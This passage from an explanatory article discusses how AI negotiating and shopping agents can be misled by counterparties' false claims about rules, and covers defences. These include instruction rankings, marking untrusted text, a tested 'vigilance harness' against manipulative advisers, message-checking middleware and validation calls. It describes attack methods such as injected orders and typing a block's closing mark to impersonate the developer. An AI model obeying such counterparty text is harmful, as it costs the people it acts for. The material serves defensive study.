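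A fixed floor also blocks good deals if the documented rule is wrong. If the display did swap the shares, the tool would block a deal recorded as 5 but worth 95. The developer needs a way to update the rule the tool uses, and only an independent source should be able to trigger the update. The model still has to find the claims in the counterparty's messages, because this requires understanding language.

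### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to treat text differently depending on where it comes from. OpenAI gives its own fixed rules the most authority, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it to them. For example, a user who asks for a new software feature implicitly wants the model to follow the relevant instructions in the project's README file. OpenAI clarified this point in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

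This ranking protects an agent from orders such as "submit 3 now", provided that the application labels the counterparty's text correctly. The text is easy to mislabel. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) includes sample code for a bargaining experiment that stores each agent's messages in the other agent's history under the role "user", which is also the role of the person the agent works for. Under OpenAI's ranking, an unquoted order from the counterparty would then have a user's authority, although the model might work out from context that the sender is an opponent.

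OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted text in a specially marked block if one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON. The software also has to escape special characters, which means converting them so they count as ordinary text. Without this step, a counterparty could type the mark that closes the block and make the rest of its message look like the developer's.

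An agent with a perfect ranking of whose orders to follow still needs a way to decide which factual claims to believe. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a bike and mentions that buyers have 48 hours to answer a counteroffer. The marketplace's own record shows 20 hours left, and the seller writes that there is one hour left. The agent should follow the user's orders but believe the record about the deadline, even though the record is a tool output with no authority to give orders. An agent that used its ranking of orders to judge facts would believe the user and could miss the deadline and lose the bike.

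Both companies give some advice about reliability. OpenAI tells models to consider how trustworthy a tool is, along with any counterparty it connects them to. An instruction file in the project's own folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves no trust. Anthropic writes that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Claude can also be suspicious of another agent once that agent is clearly acting in bad faith. In August 2026, OpenAI updated its spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to the problem of rule claims than a ranking of instructions is.

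This kind of advice works best when something looks wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The model notices an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication, which a real IT department would be unlikely to want, and asks the user to confirm. A false maximum bid on the same wiki would probably not stand out.

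Advice about caution can also mislead an agent that applies it too broadly. Anthropic says Claude should be wary of messages that arrive from a user but supposedly come from the business that deployed it. Claude can be less wary if the messages ask it to be more cautious, for instance by not swearing. That makes sense for behaviour that might offend or harm someone. But "don't bid above 3" also sounds cautious, and the principal could lose the item if the agent follows it.

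### Judging an action without hearing the argument for it

Robinson and colleagues tested a different approach, which keeps persuasive text away from the part of the system that makes the decision. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they gave six models three kinds of task:

- **Web navigation:** find a safe download of a video game demo among sites that carry viruses (4 tasks).
- **Online commerce:** choose the best of four listings and avoid a scam (10 tasks).
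- **Code merging:** choose the one of four code changes that safely fixes a security flaw (10 tasks).

The researchers based the websites and listings on real ones, including real scams. At each decision, the agent also received a short suggestion from an adviser, played by GPT-5. The researchers gave the adviser the right answer and told it either to recommend that answer or to steer the agent away from it.

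Bad advice cut the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least, at 27.8 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost the most, at 48.3. The other four models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation but lost only 10 points in code merging. Results for single models are rough, because web navigation had only four tasks and the 75-point drop amounts to three of them. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

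When asked, the models could often tell that the advice was bad. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action on a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice. The researchers conclude that the models trusted the adviser too readily and didn't use their own ability to evaluate its advice.

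The "vigilance harness", software that runs around the model, splits each decision into three separate queries. In the first, the model reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the advice. In the third, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness then uses a formula to pick between the recommended action and the model's own choice.

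The formula uses three quantities:

- *v* is the rating of the recommended action, from −1 to 1.
- λ is the current estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5.
- τ is how often the agent succeeds on its own.

Suppose a rival in the auction claims that there is a cap and recommends bidding 3. The query that rates this action sees the public rules, which mention no cap, and expects a bid of 3 to lose. It gives a *v* of −0.6. The harness converts this into the likelihood of such a rating if the adviser is benevolent:

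(1 + *v*) / 2 = 0.2.

The likelihood if the adviser is malicious is the remaining 0.8. With λ at 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2

that the adviser is benevolent. The harness moves λ only part of the way towards this figure. The step is half the size of the rating, ignoring its sign, times the gap:

new λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41.

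If the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ. With τ at 0.7, the agent ignores the adviser and bids 15.

The table shows average success across all six models. The warning was a short addition to the prompt, telling the agent that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow the advice only if it believed the advice was right.

| | Bad advice | Good advice |
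|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness raised success under bad advice by 36.4 percentage points, about twice as much as the warning did, but lowered success under good advice by 17.2 points. Without any adviser, the models succeeded 71% of the time. Good advice improved on that by about 20 points without the harness and by less than 3 points with it.

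The formula helps explain why. If λ starts at 0.5, a single update can only move it to between 0.25 and 0.75. With τ at 0.7, the agent follows the first recommendation only if *v* is above about 0.89. With τ at 0.8, it never does, and with τ at 0.2, it always does. The published results for shopping and code merging, where the agent makes one decision per task, fit this well. With τ at 0.2, every agent succeeded when the advice was good and failed when it was bad. With τ at 0.8, agents succeeded about as often as they did alone, whether the advice was good or bad, so the harness protected capable agents in these tests largely by not using the advice.

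The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness. The harness also costs more to run because it used more output tokens on average than the warning.

### Why the harness could reject a true rule change

Now suppose the cap is real and an honest bystander recommends bidding 3. The query that rates this action still includes only the public rules, so *v* is −0.6 again. The agent bids 15, and the system resets the bid to zero. The rating also lowers the bystander's credibility, λ, even though the warning was true. If the bystander gives another true warning in a later auction and gets the same rating, λ falls again, from 0.41 to 0.33.

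This was less of a problem in Robinson and colleagues' tasks because the agent could usually judge the recommended action from material it already had, such as the code or the listings. A claim about the rules is different because, if true, it changes what each action is worth. If a query leaves out the claim, the answer can't reflect that change.

A developer could fix this by checking the claim before rating the action. After the validation call, the software would add to the other queries the fact that the system records a bid of 15 as 0, but would leave out the bystander's message. That fact would be a good reason to choose 3, both in the query that rates the advice and in the one that chooses independently. If the rival's claim about a cap were false, the same call would show that the system records 15 as 15. The harness would still keep persuasive wording out of the decision, but would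 no longer rely on outdated rules. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### A checkpoint between the agents

Albayaydh and Zhao put the check between the two agents instead. Their middleware, a program, inspects messages before the other side receives them. The agents send these messages through Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for communication between AI agents. The designer gives the program a schema and a list of invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout the negotiation. In their bargaining protocol, for example, each offer must raise the turn number by one, the shares can't add up to more than the whole, and nobody can change the deadline once the task has begun.

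If a message breaks one of these conditions, the middleware returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is valid but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the middleware delivers it with a note. It also logs every message, which would help an agent establish later who claimed what.

The researchers tested the middleware on two Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over two goods. Each model played 30 games in free conversation, 30 with a fixed message format, and 30 with both the format and the middleware. With the format alone, every game ended in a deal. In free conversation, the rate was 93% for one model and about 97% for the other after the researchers corrected for deals their software had missed.

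Adding the middleware made results more consistent. The standard deviation of the share of available value that the agents captured fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger one. With 30 games per condition, the second difference could easily be due to chance. The average share barely changed, rising from 76% to 78% for the smaller model and falling from 84% to 83% for the larger one. The researchers didn't have either agent lie about the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much the middleware protects against a hostile counterparty.

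Middleware that checks offers against a schema would catch some false claims. If a game has ten turns and the counterparty sends an offer whose deadline field contains turn 3, the middleware can reject the offer. But if the counterparty leaves the field correct and writes "the system closes after turn 3" in an accompanying message, the offer still fits the schema. A 95/5 split accompanied by a claim that the shares are swapped would also pass, because the shares add up to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the middleware can't detect manipulation in ordinary language that stays within the format.

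A designer could block such stories by removing free text, but that would also block a bystander's true warning about a cap. A less drastic option would be for the middleware to attach the real deadline and the current offer's recorded terms to every message it delivers. The agent would still see the false sentence, but with the correct figure beside it.

### What the environment's designer can do

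The designer of a marketplace can answer most questions about its rules before a counterparty does. Each turn, the environment should show the agent the permitted actions, the time remaining, the terms currently on offer and what happens if the agent does nothing. It should also state how it computes payoffs and how it handles input it can't parse. TERMS-Bench is missing a rule about garbled replies, so a counterparty could make one up.

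This information has to arrive through a channel the counterparty can't write to, so a "[System]" label in the chat isn't enough. The operator could provide the rules and live state through a separate tool, and either put the counterparty's notes in a clearly marked field or leave them out. OpenAI recommends giving models enough information about each tool to judge how trustworthy it is and what side effects it might have. For a marketplace tool, that should include who writes each field.

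When the rules change, the operator should update this channel at the same time as the software and show when the change took effect. An agent that hears about an emergency cap could then confirm it immediately, even if the help page isn't updated for another hour.

When the displayed rules are unclear, an agent can use a validation call to test an action without submitting it. OpenAI lists a successful dry run among the precautions a model can take before an irreversible action, but the environment has to support dry runs. The result is reliable only if the call uses the same parser and validator as a real submission. The call should return the outcome and the action as the system would record it. An agent that tested accepting a 95/5 split would see that it would receive 5 units and wouldn't have to work out whether the display swaps the two shares.

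The call should not use up one of the agent's turns, and the clock should stop during the call, as it does when a judge pauses a *Magic* match.

A carelessly designed validation call could reveal the other side's secrets. If eBay buyers could validate offers of £50, £55 and £60 in turn, they would soon find the hidden limit below which a seller declines offers. The call should therefore test an offer only against the public rules. A buyer would still have to make a real offer to test what a seller says about that limit.

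The rules might also change between the validation and the real bid, so the system could return a version number with each validation result, and the agent could include that number in its bid. If the rules had changed, the system would refuse the bid and send the new rules.

An agent is generally safer when its environment rejects an invalid action than when it silently changes the action. If an auction rejected invalid bids with an explanation and let bidders try again before the close, an agent that heard about a cap could bid 15 and drop to 3 only if the first bid was rejected.
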